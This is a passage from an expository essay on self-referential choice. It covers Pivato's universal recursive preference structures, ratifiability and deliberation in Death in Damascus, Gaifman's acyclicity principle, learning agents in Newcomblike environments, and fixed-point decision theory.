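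In a finite set, distinct points can't be arbitrarily close, so every preference is continuous and the shortage remains. Full autonomy therefore needs infinitely many types. Pivato takes them from Cantor space, whose points are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Two sequences that first differ at position N are a distance of 2⁻ᴺ apart, so the more initial digits they share, the closer they are. A preference for every type that begins with 1 over every type that begins with 0 is continuous, because sequences that are close enough share their first digit. A preference for types with finitely many 1s over types with infinitely many is discontinuous, because a sequence of one kind can share any number of initial digits with a sequence of the other.

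Proposition 1.4 of Pivato's paper shows that when T is Cantor space, there is a fully autonomous structure for any compact metric space X. In the proof, the continuous preferences over T × X also form a compact metric space, and by a standard theorem in topology, every such space is the image of Cantor space under some continuous function.

A rough count shows why this doesn't contradict Cantor's theorem. One can list countably many small regions of T × X such that the answers to a sequence of yes-or-no questions about them fully describe any continuous preference. The questions are whether the preference covers anything in region 1, whether it ranks everything in region 1 above everything in region 2, and so on. Cantor space contains every infinite sequence of such answers, so it has enough points to label all the continuous preferences.

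As a result, some attitudes are no longer admissible. Suppose someone thinks it better to have no craving for cigarettes than to have a strong one, but thinks that even the slightest craving is no better than a strong one. This preference is discontinuous at zero, so such a purist has no type. This is a problem only if we regard such purism as a possible outlook, rather than as an idealization of a less sharp one.

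In the structure of Proposition 1.4, several types may have the same preference. A type might still rank one of these types above another, as if they differed in something other than their preferences. Pivato calls a structure *perfectly autonomous* if each admissible preference belongs to exactly one type.

### Building the universal structure

Pivato obtains a perfectly autonomous structure for every compact Hausdorff X by building the types in stages:

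1. T₀ contains a single blank type.
2. T₁ = Pref(X) contains the preferences over outcomes.
3. T₂ = Pref(T₁ × X) contains the preferences over pairs of a T₁ preference and an outcome.
4. T₃ = Pref(T₂ × X), and so on without end.

The stages grow quickly. If the outcomes are x and y, T₁ has five members: x above y, y above x, neither above the other, and two preferences that each consider only one outcome. T₁ × X then has ten pairs, and T₂ has more than six trillion members.

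Unlike the earlier stacks of layers, this one has a rule for simplifying each preference to one at the stage below. The rule simplifies a T₂ preference by ignoring the T₁ preferences in the pairs and putting x above y only if every pair containing x is above every pair containing y. If someone would rather have x than y, whatever her tastes, her preference simplifies to "x above y". If she would rather have y and like it than have x and dislike it, her simplified preference does not rank x above y. The same idea links T₃ to T₂, and so on up the stack.

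A type in the final structure is an infinite sequence t₀, t₁, t₂, … with one member from each stage, where each member is the simplified version of the next. The set of all these sequences, T∞, is called the limit of the stages.

We can see how a sequence can rank sequences by looking at the operation that turns a set T into Pref(T × X). It turns T₀ into T₁, T₁ into T₂, and so on, so applying it to each set in the list T₀, T₁, T₂, … gives the same list without T₀, which has the same limit. If the operation also turns the limit of the old list into the limit of the new one, then T∞ and Pref(T∞ × X) are the same space up to relabeling.

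The hard part is proving that this condition holds, which Pivato does in another working paper, *Compact spaces of continuous preferences*. Each continuous preference over T∞ × X corresponds to a consistent sequence of simplified preferences, one at each finite stage, and every consistent sequence comes from exactly one such preference. Each type is a whole stack, and the items it ranks include whole stacks, whereas no layer in the layered models could rank the whole stack.

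### Terminal coalgebras and Lambek's theorem

In the language of category theory, the limit is a *terminal coalgebra*. A coalgebra consists of some states and a rule that unfolds each state into something made from states. For example, a machine might display a digit in each state and then move to a next state. From any starting state, it produces an infinite sequence of digits. The set of all such sequences is itself a machine of this kind. In the state 3, 1, 4, …, it displays 3 and moves to the state 1, 4, …. A coalgebra is terminal if every coalgebra of the same kind has exactly one faithful translation into it. The machine of sequences is terminal because the only faithful translation from any other digit machine sends each state to the sequence it produces.

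In a recursive preference structure, the states are types, and each type has a preference over pairs of a type and an outcome. A translation is a continuous function that maps the types of one structure to types of another. It is faithful if the preference of each type's image is the type's original preference with every type replaced by its image. When several types have the same image, one pair in the new structure beats another only if all the original pairs mapped to the first beat all those mapped to the second.

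Theorem 2.4, Pivato's main result, states that for every compact Hausdorff X there is a terminal recursive preference structure, which he calls *universal*. By a theorem of Joachim Lambek, the function p in such a structure matches types and admissible preferences one to one. The proof is short:

1. Let T be the set of types in the universal structure. The preferences in Pref(T × X) can serve as the types of another recursive preference structure, which describes everything one level deeper.
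2. Because T is terminal, there is a faithful translation q from Pref(T × X) back to T.
3. Applying p and then q translates T into itself. Leaving every type alone does so too, and there is only one such translation, so q undoes p.
4. Because q is faithful, applying q and then p has the same effect as applying "p and then q" one level deeper. Step 3 showed that this changes nothing, so p also undoes q.

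T is therefore a fixed point of the operation that turns a set of types into a set of preferences over those types and the outcomes. Every admissible preference belongs to exactly one type.

The universal structure is large even with only two outcomes. Its types form a copy of Cantor space for any finite number of outcomes greater than one, though it has only one type when there is a single outcome.

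Game theorists build related spaces for players who reason about one another. Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, construct a universal structure from hierarchies of choice functions, which need not come from any ranking. Arvanitis, Argyropoulos and Vassilakis (2025) treat universal spaces of preferences and of choices as limits of infinite regresses. "Universal" has several meanings in this literature. *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems* (2017) uses it only for structures that are terminal, have a type for every possible belief, and have no redundant types. In Pivato's setting, a terminal structure automatically has the other two properties, with preferences in place of beliefs.

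### Types that merge

Pivato describes the universal structure as one in which any other structure can be "represented", but the translation may lose a great deal. His Example 2.1(b) has two types, s and t, and two outcomes, x and y:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of type t | (t, x) | (s, x) | (s, y) | (t, y) |
| Ranking of type s | (s, x) | (t, x) | (t, y) | (s, y) |

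Swapping the names s and t turns each ranking into the other. The two types differ only in which one each regards as itself, and the universal structure merges them into a single type. This type prefers x to y and considers no type except itself.

Scott and Bob merge too, although they like different drinks. Suppose we give them one name. The merged type would prefer scotch only if every pair with scotch beat every pair with bourbon. That isn't true in Scott's ranking, where Bob with bourbon beats Bob with scotch, or in Bob's. Neither ranking puts every pair with bourbon above every pair with scotch either. Both rankings therefore reduce to no preference between the drinks, so the merger is a faithful translation into a structure with one type. That structure has its own translation into the universal structure. Since Scott and Bob have only one translation into the universal structure, it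 must be the merger followed by this second translation, which removes their disagreement about whisky.

Pivato recognizes that the translation might collapse all types into one. Proposition 2.7 guarantees that types stay distinct if they disagree about outcomes strongly enough to override all their preferences about types, but it doesn't cover milder disagreements. For example, if Scott would rather drink scotch as anybody than bourbon as anybody, and Bob feels the same way about bourbon, they remain two types.

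### Recursive optimality

A pair (t\*, x\*) is *recursively optimal* if t\*, the type in the pair itself, considers the pair and ranks no other pair above it. We can find such pairs by listing, for each type, the pairs that no other pair beats in its ranking, and then looking for types that appear on their own lists. These types are fixed points of a set-valued function, as in Kakutani's theorem.

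In Example 2.1(b), t ranks (t, x) first and s ranks (s, x) first, so both pairs are recursively optimal.

If we exchange the two rankings, t ranks (s, x) first and s ranks (t, x) first. Each type would rather be the other, so nothing is recursively optimal, just as the equation n = 1 − n has no solution when n must be 0 or 1. The universal structure merges these two types as well, and the merged type ranks being itself with outcome x first. Pivato proves that a faithful translation always preserves recursive optimality, but this example shows that such a translation can also create it.

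With a continuous range of types, Brouwer's theorem can guarantee that a solution exists. In another of Pivato's examples, each type has an ideal pair and ranks all pairs by their distance from it. Suppose that types are degrees of ambition from 0 to 1 and outcomes are weekly working hours. Someone with ambition t would ideally have ambition 0.2 + 0.5t and work 30 + 25t hours. The most ambitious people would like their ambition to be 0.7, and the least ambitious would like theirs to be 0.2. Solving t = 0.2 + 0.5t gives t = 0.4, for which the ideal working week is 40 hours. Only this pair is recursively optimal, because anyone with a different pair would prefer their ideal to it.

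If the ideal ambition is instead 1 − t, the solution is 0.5. Everyone above 0.5 would like to be the same distance below it, and vice versa.

These two fixed points behave differently if people act on their wishes repeatedly. Under the rule 0.2 + 0.5t, someone who starts at 1 moves to 0.7, then 0.55, then 0.475, and gets ever closer to 0.4. Such a fixed point is called attracting, because applying the function repeatedly moves nearby values towards it. Under the rule 1 − t, someone who starts at 0.9 moves to 0.1, then back to 0.9, and keeps alternating between the two. Both 0.4 and 0.5 pass Pivato's test, which depends only on the pair itself, not on how anyone might reach it.

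Brouwer's theorem doesn't cover every space of types. In Cantor space, flipping every digit is continuous and moves every point. If each type's ideal were the type with every digit flipped, no type would be satisfied.

### What self-approval can justify

Recursive optimality is Pivato's version of preference maximization for an agent who also chooses her own preferences. It is a reasonable minimum requirement, since an agent who fails it would rather be someone else or have something else, by her own standards. It is much less useful for deciding which type to become.

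Pivato points out that two recursively optimal pairs can each rank themselves above the other. The stubborn versions of Scott and Bob, who don't merge in the universal structure, are an example. Scott ranks himself with scotch first, and Bob ranks himself with bourbon first. An agent who could become either can't use self-approval to choose between them, because Scott's ranking favors being Scott and Bob's favors being Bob.

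Some types also satisfy recursive optimality too easily. A fully autonomous structure must include a type that ranks nothing above anything else, since the empty ranking is a continuous partial order. That type is recursively optimal with every outcome, so an agent could meet the requirement by ceasing to care. Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction had the same weakness, since it gave no grounds for favoring a recovered addict over one who had stopped minding the addiction.

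Another difficulty is that recursive optimality ignores where the agent starts. In the earlier example, leaving working hours aside, the person with ambition 1 has an ideal of 0.7. Suppose she foresees that on reaching 0.7 she would want 0.55, and that she would eventually approach 0.4. By her present standards, moving to 0.4 would gain her nothing, because 0.4 and 1 are both 0.3 away from her ideal. If the rule were 0.1 + 0.75t, the fixed point would still be 0.4, but her present ideal would be 0.85. She would be 0.15 away from it if she stayed at 1 and 0.45 away if she moved to 0.4. She would therefore have good reason not to start changing, even though 0.4 is the only level at which her ideal would equal her ambition.

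A larger set of types makes the choice harder. Because faithful translations preserve recursive optimality, the universal structure contains a counterpart of every recursively optimal pair in every other structure with the same outcomes. Pivato measures autonomy by the range of preferences open to an agent. By this measure, an agent has the most autonomy possible in the universal structure, but no further basis for choosing among those preferences.

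### Comparison with reflective stability

Recursive optimality resembles reflective consistency with respect to the agent's whole type, because a recursively optimal agent has no objection to a successor with the same preferences. Reflective stability would also require that none of the agent's top-ranked pairs contain another type. The stubborn Scott and Bob meet this requirement, but the type that cares about nothing does not.

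The comparison is imperfect because Pivato's agent can combine any type with any outcome, whereas an agent that builds a successor must accept the outcome the successor chooses. Suppose Scott's ranking, from best to worst, is Bob with scotch, Scott with scotch, Bob with bourbon, and Scott with bourbon. Being Scott with scotch is not recursively optimal, since Scott would rather be Bob with scotch. But if each chooses his own drink, Bob will choose bourbon. Scott ranks that below his present situation, so he will decline to become Bob and is stable in practice, although he fails Pivato's test.

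The agent that cares only about paperclips shows the opposite mismatch. In Pivato's model, it ranks pairs only by the number of paperclips. It is recursively optimal with the largest possible number, but it would be equally satisfied as a type that hates paperclips if the number stayed the same. Its reflective stability comes from a link between type and outcome, since what a successor wants affects how many paperclips there will be, and Pivato's pairs leave that link out. Newcomb's problem has such a link too. An agent can rank being a two-boxer with $1,001,000 very highly, but it will almost never get that pair if the predictor is reliable.

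The model also leaves out uncertainty. Pivato's agent has full information, so she knows what every type would prefer and has no beliefs that could be wrong. Because the model has no time either, she chooses her type and outcome together, the change itself has no drawbacks, and she never has to live as one of the types in between. Pettigrew observes that values can change gradually or abruptly, and because of an outside force, something within the person or nothing in particular. A recursive preference structure describes how each type would judge the result of such a change, but not how the change happens.

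## Choices that change their own evaluation: ratifiability and deliberation

Pivato's model leaves out a circularity that an agent can face when she is unsure about the world. Making up her mind may give her new evidence about what her options are worth. If an act usually turns out badly for people who choose it, then leaning towards it is a reason to reconsider.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard example in 1978. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) traces the story back to at least the ninth century. A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man can stay where he is or ride to Aleppo overnight. Death works from an appointment book written weeks earlier using reliable predictions, and the man will die if and only if the book names the city he is in.

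Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, the ride subtracts 1, and the predictions are perfect. The man can't change the book, so a causal decision theorist in his place would ask which city it probably names. His best evidence is what he is likely to do. If p is his credence (degree of belief) that he will go to Aleppo, then p is also his credence that Death will be there. Going is therefore worth 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p, and staying is worth 10p.

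| Credence in going to Aleppo | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 10 |

Going looks better by 9 if he is certain that he will stay, and staying looks better by 11 if he is certain that he will go. The two acts are equally good only when 9 − 10p = 10p, which gives p = 0.45.

Evidential decision theory doesn't have this problem. Conditional on either choice, the man dies, but if he goes he also pays for the ride (−1 instead of 0), so he should stay.

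A causal decision theorist who ignores the evidence from his own choice until he has made it can lose money. *Death in Damascus*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, describes an agent that picks a city and at the same time decides whether to pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives. If the agent thinks it has an even chance of surviving and doesn't update while deciding, it buys the ticket. It then realizes that its choice of city has probably doomed it, and sells the ticket back for a cent.

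### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, came to think that it gives the wrong advice in Newcomb's problem. In 1983 he proposed a correction, which was to choose only ratifiable acts, meaning acts that still look best once the agent is certain of choosing them. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Let K range over the states of the world that the agent's acts cannot influence, and let V(B & K) be the value of doing B in state K. The value of B to an agent who is certain of choosing A is

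U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(B & K)

and A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every available act B.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing looks better whichever choice the agent is certain of making, so it is the only ratifiable act, as Jeffrey wanted. In the Damascus case, being certain of choosing either city makes the other look better, so neither pure choice is ratifiable, just as x = 1 − x has no solution when x can only be 0 or 1.

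Ratifiability is a weaker kind of self-approval than reflective stability. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but a causal decision theorist who could rewrite itself before the prediction would become a one-boxer.

Skyrms also shows that the lack of a ratifiable act limits what agents can know about themselves. Suppose the man in Damascus expects no further information and knows that he will take an act with the highest expected utility. If he also knows how he would break a tie, he can work out what he will do, and that act has to be ratifiable. No act is ratifiable, so he cannot know all this. If he doesn't know how he would break a tie, his credence in going must be exactly 0.45. At any other value one act would be better, and he would know that he was about to take it.

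### Skyrms's deliberation in small steps

Skyrms also described how an agent might arrive at such a credence. The agent calculates the expected utility of each act, slightly raises its credence in the acts whose expected utility is above its current overall expectation, and then recalculates with the new credences.

For example, suppose that at each step the man adds to p one hundredth of the difference between the value of going and the value of staying. His new credence is p + 0.01(9 − 20p) = 0.8p + 0.09. Starting from 0.9, he moves to 0.81, then 0.738, then about 0.68. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.45, so 0.45 is an attracting fixed point.

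With steps ten times as large, the rule becomes 0.9 − p, and a man who starts at 0.6 alternates between 0.6 and 0.3 forever. Armendt reports that continuous adjustment always converges in this problem, and that separate steps also converge if they shrink suitably over time. With more than two acts, convergence is harder to guarantee.

The man may have to act before p reaches 0.45. Armendt thinks causal decision theory is still a good guide for him, because he can use it to work out which act is best by his current beliefs. If the last caravan leaves when p is 0.738, staying is worth 7.38 and going is worth 1.62, so he should stay. James Joyce, whose view Armendt discusses, holds that a rational agent must first use all the relevant information he can get without losing anything. Thinking further would give the man more information, so on Joyce's view he should continue to the equilibrium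 if he loses nothing by doing so.

### Arntzenius's deliberational decision theory

Arntzenius, in *No Regrets* (2008), treats the equilibrium as a requirement of rationality. He thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision, and he uses an example adapted from Andy Egan to show how causal decision theory breaks this rule. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, while not pressing is worth 0.

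Johnny is only 1% sure that he is a psychopath, so pressing seems to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. But he thinks that 90% of people who would press the button are psychopaths. Once he is certain that he will press it, pressing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. If he becomes certain that he won't press it, he also becomes certain that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing is then worth 10.

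Arntzenius requires Johnny's credences to be in equilibrium at the end of his deliberation. They are in equilibrium when his credence in being a psychopath is 1/11 and his credence in pressing is 10/99, or about 10%. (Arntzenius gives 9/110 and 10/110, but at those credences pressing is still worth 1.) Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium whenever the updating rule is continuous and there are finitely many acts and states. Arntzenius then drops deliberation, since an ideally rational person would never have the wrong credences in the first place.

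Egan regards cases like this as counterexamples to causal decision theory, because pressing the button seems plainly irrational. Armendt, discussing a similar example, replies that this intuition comes from deliberating for one step and then stopping. After one more step, Johnny expects not to press, concludes that he is probably not a psychopath, and finds pressing attractive again.

### Several equilibria

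In Skyrms's "Nice Demon" problem, a demon predicts which act the agent will take. If the prediction is right, act 1 pays 1 and act 2 pays 2. If it is wrong, the agent gets nothing. Let p be the agent's credence in taking act 2. Act 1 is worth 1 − p and act 2 is worth 2p, so there are equilibria at p = 0, p = ⅓ and p = 1.

Both acts are ratifiable, so Jeffrey's test doesn't rule out either one. In Skyrms's dynamics, the act the agent ends up taking depends on where p starts. The equilibrium at p = ⅓ is repelling, and an agent who starts below it ends up taking act 1. In Skyrms's example p starts at 0.1, which makes act 1 worth 0.9 and act 2 only 0.2. The agent therefore ends up with a payoff of 1 when it could have had 2.

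Arntzenius adds the rule that, in such cases, an ideally rational person is in the equilibrium with the highest utility. Here that means taking act 2. The answer is sensible, but the rule doesn't follow from causal decision theory. An agent who is certain of taking act 1 expects to get nothing from act 2. To see that the other equilibrium is better, she has to ask what she would expect if she were certain of taking act 2, which is how evidential decision theory compares acts.

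*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) uses the same rule in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can also bet on whether the prediction was right. One variant has two stable equilibria. In the one with the higher expected causal utility, the agent takes one box and bets that the prediction was right, as evidential decision theory also recommends.

The Nice Demon is also a counterexample to Jeffrey's hope that evidential and causal decision theory would agree by the time the agent acts. The evidential values of the two acts stay at 1 and 2 throughout deliberation, whereas a causal agent about to take act 1 values them at 1 and 0. Skyrms proves that no coherent and continuous model of deliberation makes the two theories agree in every case.

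### Can anyone perform a credence of 0.45?

The man in Damascus has to stay or go, but a credence of 0.45 that he will go to Aleppo is not a decision to do either. He could use a device that sends him to Aleppo with a probability of 45%. This helps if Death can foresee the probability but not the result. Skyrms points out that randomizing may be costly, and that the demon in such a story might foresee the result as well. Arntzenius adds that people rarely have such a device, and that someone who did would face a different problem, with a separate act for each probability the device could be set to.

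Arntzenius therefore concludes that decision theory evaluates credences in acts and not the acts themselves, a view he calls "odd, to say the least". Schwarz considers a similar reading of Skyrms, in which being undecided is just having certain credences, and not having an intention that some chance process resolves. Schwarz says he isn't sure what the man should do. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal often relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities.

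Armendt's simpler answer is that the two acts are equally good at 0.45, so the man can just pick one. He will have grounds for regret as soon as he picks, but that is true of anything he could do, and Armendt and Joyce don't think it makes his choice irrational. I don't find this answer mysterious, because the equilibrium describes the beliefs by which he judges his acts, and he doesn't have to perform it.

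It leaves a harder problem, raised by Arif Ahmed. Suppose the man can pay a small fee to let a fair coin choose the city, and Death cannot predict the coin. The coin gives him an even chance of survival and an even chance of paying for the ride, so it is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 before the fee. At p = 0.45 each city already seems worth 4.5, so he won't pay even a cent for the coin. But Death predicts his own choices perfectly, so without the coin he is certain to die.

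In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz replies on behalf of causal decision theory that the man cannot rationally resolve to stay or to go, since either resolution would undermine itself. This explains why the man wavers, but in the only equilibrium Schwarz finds, he is undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin, so he still turns down his only chance of survival.

### Gaifman's principle of acyclicity

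Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, would not let the man calculate p at all. He compares such reasoning to the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". To find out whether that sentence is true, we would first have to know whether it is true, so it has no conditions under which it is true or false.

His simplest example is the Irrational Man. Adam may take one or two boxes, each containing $10, and a completely trustworthy Mr. Z promises him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, but taking it to get the bonus would be rational, so he wouldn't get the bonus. Taking two boxes to get the bonus fails for the same reason. Gaifman concludes that the promise can't give Adam a reason to do anything, so he should ignore it and take the $20. Mr. Z's condition still has a meaning for everyone else. If Adam takes one box on a whim,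 he will get the bonus.

The principle of acyclicity generalizes this. An agent's reasons for choosing may refer to the available options, but not in any essential way to the agent's own choosing among them. Gaifman makes an exception for choices meant as signals to other people. For example, someone may meet a friend at the airport mainly to show her friend that she chose to come.

Gaifman defends the principle because he thinks breaking it is incoherent, not only because it blocks paradoxes. Reasons are supposed to settle a choice, so they cannot depend on how the choice turns out. I can try not to hurt a friend, but I can't separately try not to hurt her intentionally, because I can bring about an action but not my reasons for it. The principle therefore excludes self-supporting loops as well as self-contradictory ones. If Mr. Z promises the bonus for acting rationally, Adam can expect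 to get it, but the bonus gives him no extra reason to take both boxes.

A story about Cassandra shows how the principle applies to predictions. She warns Eve not to lend money to Clive, but also predicts that Eve will lend it anyway. Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 80%, which makes the loan look bad. But refusing would prove the second prediction wrong and reduce the weight to, say, 70%, at which the loan looks good. Lending would prove that prediction right and make the loan look bad again. Gaifman argues that Eve can't base her choice on Cassandra's opinion while also treating that choice as evidence of how reliable Cassandra is, so she should ignore the second prediction and refuse.

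It follows that agents who are still deliberating should not assign probabilities to their own choices. This seems too strict, since people often have a fair idea of whether they will accept a job offer. Gaifman replies that such people have in effect handed the decision to a partner who acts on feeling, and are predicting what the partner will do. This reply saves the principle but makes it hard to imagine what could count as a counterexample.

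In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gaifman rejects the argument that two similar players should cooperate because they reason alike. The argument relies on the player's own choosing, and the player can continue it to the opposite conclusion, that if the other player will cooperate for this reason, it is better to defect. Similarity also doesn't show that the players' acts are correlated, since two identical coins tossed in separate rooms land independently. But the coin comparison doesn't fit exact copies of a deterministic program, which must give the same output for the same input. Gaifman does accept cooperation when independent facts show that the two players' acts tend to match, and the shared program seems to be such a fact.

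In Newcomb's problem, the principle requires the agent to treat her choice as probabilistically independent of anything on which she thinks it has no bearing. If she thinks it has no bearing on the contents of the opaque box, she should take both boxes. But Gaifman imagines her watching many rounds, in which one-boxers nearly always find the million and two-boxers nearly always don't. He thinks she would then have to accept that her choice does have a bearing on the contents, although they are already fixed, and take one box, a conclusion he sums up as "Agency wins". The principle is therefore compatible with either choice, and which one it recommends depends on what she thinks her choice has a bearing on.

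### Learning agents and ratifiable policies

Eve can decide to disregard a prediction about herself, but a program that learns from rewards may be unable to, because its own behavior has already affected those rewards. For example, if other drivers know that a certain model of self-driving car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often, so a careful maneuver earns less reward than it would if the car were usually aggressive.

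In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study environments in which rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its actions. The policy may randomize. Their agents are value-based, which means that they estimate how much reward each action brings in each state and favor the actions with the highest estimates. The main theorem has two conditions:

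- **The agent is greedy in the limit.** The probability that it takes an action whose estimated value is clearly below the best goes to zero.
- **Its estimates are accurate in the limit.** If its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values of the actions under that policy.

If such an agent's policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable in every state that the agent visits infinitely often, meaning that each action the policy takes there is a best action given that policy. Otherwise the estimates would eventually reveal a better action, and the agent would switch to it. The second condition holds for standard methods such as Q-learning if the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, never stops exploring and has suitable learning rates, and if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy.

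In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p gets 10p on average from one-boxing and 10p + 5 from two-boxing. Two-boxing looks better by 5 whatever p is, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5. The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10, but the agents in the theorem cannot converge to it.

This depends on the predictor responding to the policy. Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor foresees each individual action with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. An agent that stops exploring can also get stuck on one-boxing, because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would pay.

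The Damascus example shows a smaller loss. Suppose Death knows the man's policy and chooses a city with the same probabilities. The average reward of going to Aleppo with probability p is p(9 − 10p) + (1 − p)10p = 19p − 20p², which reaches its maximum of 4.5125 at p = 0.475. The only ratifiable policy is still p = 0.45, which gives 4.5.

Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment is continuous, but an agent may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus without a travel cost, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. An agent that takes the action it estimates to be best, except for random experiments that become rarer over time, never gives the two cities equal probability, so its policy never converges.

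"Softmax" agents, which give every action some probability and gradually concentrate on the best, converge in many such problems if they concentrate slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a "Repellor Problem" with three actions, whose only ratifiable policy is to mix them evenly. That policy is a fixed point, but learning pushes softmax agents with nearby policies away from it. They prove that a softmax agent's policy almost surely never converges in this problem.

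One way around the theorem is to evaluate whole policies instead of actions. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that considers a range of policies and chooses the one with the best worst-case expected reward. In a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10, it takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is the best policy. They report that it also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

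In these tests the agent already had the table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. With no uncertainty about the environment, its worst-case rule is the same as maximizing ordinary expected reward, and its success comes from comparing policies. These experiments don't test whether an agent can learn how its own policy affects its environment and then choose well.

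## Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs: fixed-point decision theory

The agents in the last section affected the world through their acts and other people's predictions of those acts, but a belief can also affect the world more directly. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case called Leap, in which Bob is about to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps him, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. If he is 30% sure, he has a 30% chance. Every credence from 0 to 1 is therefore self-fulfilling, just as every number solves x = x.

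Bob can't use evidence to choose a credence, since each would be correct once he had it. Aiming for accuracy helps a little. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 if he makes the jump and 0 if he doesn't. With a credence of x, his expected inaccuracy is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at x = ½ and 0 at either end. Aiming for accuracy gives Bob a reason to be certain, but no reason to prefer being certain that he'll succeed to being certain that he'll die.

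Roth (2026), in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, takes a similar case from William James (1897), in which a climber is stuck on a precipice. The climber will succeed if he believes he can make the jump, and will hesitate and fall if he believes he can't. Roth concludes that both beliefs are equally permissible by the standards of good belief. The climber's reason for preferring the first belief is that he wants to live.

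In another of Greaves's cases, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who don't expect it. If her credence in being promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Only a credence of ½ equals the chance it produces, so she has no choice among self-fulfilling credences.

### Two constraints on belief

Abram Demski's essay *FixDT* (2023) sets out a decision theory for agents in Bob's position. Demski credits the ideas mainly to the researchers Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. Garrabrant named the theory "fixed-point decision theory".

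Most decision theories begin with an agent who already has a probability distribution. That doesn't help Bob choose among self-fulfilling beliefs, because if he happens to start out pessimistic, he will be right to stay pessimistic. FixDT instead represents a belief as a map b from probability distributions to probability distributions, where b(p) is the distribution the agent thinks would be correct if it adopted p. An ordinary belief about something that doesn't react to the agent, such as tomorrow's weather, is a constant map, so b(p) is the same for every p.

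The agent then has to settle on a distribution p that meets two constraints:

- **Epistemic constraint.** The distribution confirms itself, so b(p) = p.
- **Instrumental constraint.** No other distribution that confirms itself has a higher expected utility.

If surviving is worth 100 to Bob and falling is worth 0, a credence of p is worth 100p. All credences meet the epistemic constraint, and the instrumental constraint selects p = 1.

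Arntzenius also used expected utility to choose among several equilibria, but his equilibria themselves depended on utility. In FixDT, utility does not affect which distributions are fixed points.

This separation deals with a kind of case that Greaves found especially hard. Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children are indoors. Each of the ten will come out with a probability of 50% if she is certain that the visible child is there, and will definitely come out if she is certain that it isn't. If she is certain that the child is there, her expected inaccuracy about the other ten is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain that it isn't, her total inaccuracy is only 1, because she is wrong about one child and right about ten. An agent that minimizes total inaccuracy would accept this "epistemic bribe". A FixDT agent can't accept it. The child is there whatever Emily believes,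 so b always returns 1 for that child, and a credence of 0 is not a fixed point.

The epistemic constraint rules out practical bribes too. If someone offered Emily a fortune to believe that the child wasn't there, she would have to turn it down. Roth thinks that in the practical sense of "should", a person should accept such an offer, though the belief would be completely irrational. Roth avoids epistemic bribes by holding that a belief doesn't become better by causing other good beliefs. This view can still count a belief's effects on its own truth, which are the effects that matter in Leap.

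### Why the map has to be continuous

An agent may have to assign a probability to the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below ½". If it assigns 0.3, the sentence is true and the probability should have been 1. If it assigns ½ or more, the sentence is false and the probability should have been 0. The map that correctly describes this jumps from 1 to 0 at ½ and has no fixed point, so an agent with this map can't meet the epistemic constraint.

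FixDT therefore requires b to be continuous. When there are finitely many possible states of the world, the set of probability distributions over them meets the other conditions of Brouwer's theorem, so b has at least one fixed point. There is also a best one, because the fixed points of a continuous map form a closed set and expected utility varies continuously.

A continuous map can still come close to the correct one. Suppose b returns 1 for every probability up to 0.49, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 0.51 and stays there. Its only fixed point is 0.5, so the agent gives probability 0.5 to a sentence that is false, since 0.5 is not below one half. Demski defends this on the grounds that b represents how the agent forms its beliefs, which need not be the objective truth, and describes continuity as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. An alternative is to let b return a set of distributions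 and use Kakutani's theorem.

Continuity ensures that there is a fixed point but doesn't help the agent find it. Repeatedly applying b may never converge, so Demski assumes that the agent searches through all the fixed points. If b always brought distributions closer together, as the right-hand side of Hayashi's equation for patience did with value functions, repeated application would converge, but there would be only one fixed point and the agent would have no choice to make.

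### Combining beliefs

An agent can hold several beliefs of this kind at once and take a weighted average of what they return. When each belief is a constant map, the average behaves like an ordinary mixture of hypotheses. Averaging can also combine partial information. Suppose one belief is only that a shop has a 20% chance of being open, and it changes any distribution just enough to make this true. Another is only that the shop's lights are on exactly when it is open, and it rules out every other combination. When both beliefs have some weight, the natural fixed point satisfies both, with a 20% chance that the shop is open and lit and an 80% chance that it is closed and dark.

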